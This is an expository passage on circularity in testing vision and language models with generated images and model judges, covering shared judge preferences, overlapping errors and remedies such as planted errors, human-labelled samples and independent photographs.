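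A taste that all judges share may matter more than each judge's preference for its own output. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analysed an experiment in which five language models chose between product descriptions written by people and by the same five models. Every model chose GPT-4's descriptions over the human ones, 77% to 95% of the time, whereas human judges chose them 36% of the time. Across products, research abstracts and films, the extra preference for a model's own text was only 1.9 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. If judge models have a similar shared taste for generated images, replacing one with another won't remove it.

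### What a confirmed failure still proves

Critics of circular tests sometimes go too far, because a test can expose a real error even when the tested model helped to make it. ImageNet-D includes a picture of a plunger on a badminton court that CLIP labels "tennis racket". CLIP helped to select the picture, but the label is still wrong. The generator only has to draw a plunger that people recognise, which requires no understanding of plungers or of how often they turn up on badminton courts. A person can check whether the plunger is recognisable in seconds, without relying on any learned model.

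Circularity undermines claims that a model passed, that its error rate is 8%, or that it is better than another model. These claims depend both on the images that the test counted as passes and on images that it never contained.

### What each remedy removes

Choosing the generator, judge and model under test from different families removes shared parts, if the families really are separate. Company names are a poor guide to whether they are. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known link, gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases both got wrong. Using different families also reduces self-preference. *MEDLAYXPLAIN* (2026) uses a Llama model to rewrite medical text and a Qwen model to check the text against the image, then compares its automatic scores with radiologists' judgments. That comparison is still necessary because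 separate families may have learned from the same data and make the same mistakes.

A panel of judges has the same limits, though Koyama and colleagues reduced self-preference by combining several judges. Bugaud gave each family of models a single vote, so that five related models couldn't outvote all the others. On questions where the best model was right but the majority had outvoted it, this recovered the right answer about a quarter of the time.

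A less accurate judge is sometimes the better choice. In the example with 1,000 images, a judge that errs on 20% of the images, independently of the model, would expose 80 of the model's 100 errors, while the more accurate judge with shared errors exposed only 40. The less accurate judge would also produce 180 false failures instead of 40, which is acceptable if people check every report. Testers should therefore use images labelled by people to measure how much the judge's and model's errors overlap before they pick the most accurate judge.

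VLTest fixes the label before the judge sees the tested model's output, which prevents the output from influencing the judge but does not prevent the judge's other mistakes. Taking the label from the prompt makes the expected answer independent of the judge, unless the judge then filters the images. Suppose all 1,000 labels are correct, the tested model fails on 100 images, and the judge discards the 100 images on which it disagrees with the label. If 60 of the model's failures are among the discarded images, its measured error rate falls from 10% to 4.4% (40 of 900).

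Testers can measure what a judge misses by planting known errors, like the hidden control questions given to ImageNet-D's workers. The best images to plant are ones that people have confirmed the model under test got wrong. If the judge detects only 40 of 100 such errors, its mistakes overlap heavily with the model's. Planting errors reveals this overlap but does not remove it, and it covers only the kinds of error that the tester thought to plant.

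Human labels remove the judge's shared errors, but only for the images that people check, which must include passes. In the example, 60 of the 920 passes are hidden failures when the errors overlap, compared with 10 of 820 when they are independent. A random sample of 200 passes would contain about 13 hidden failures if the errors overlap and two or three if they are independent. That difference is usually enough to tell the two situations apart, which is impossible if people check only the reported failures.

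None of these checks can supply images that the generator doesn't make, so the tester also needs photographs of the same classes and conditions, chosen without the generator's help. Because photographs come from a camera, they also avoid the effects of any component that the generator shares with the other models. People need to label the photographs, since labels from the judge would reintroduce its mistakes. New photographs are safer than pictures from the web, which may already be in the training data of every model involved.
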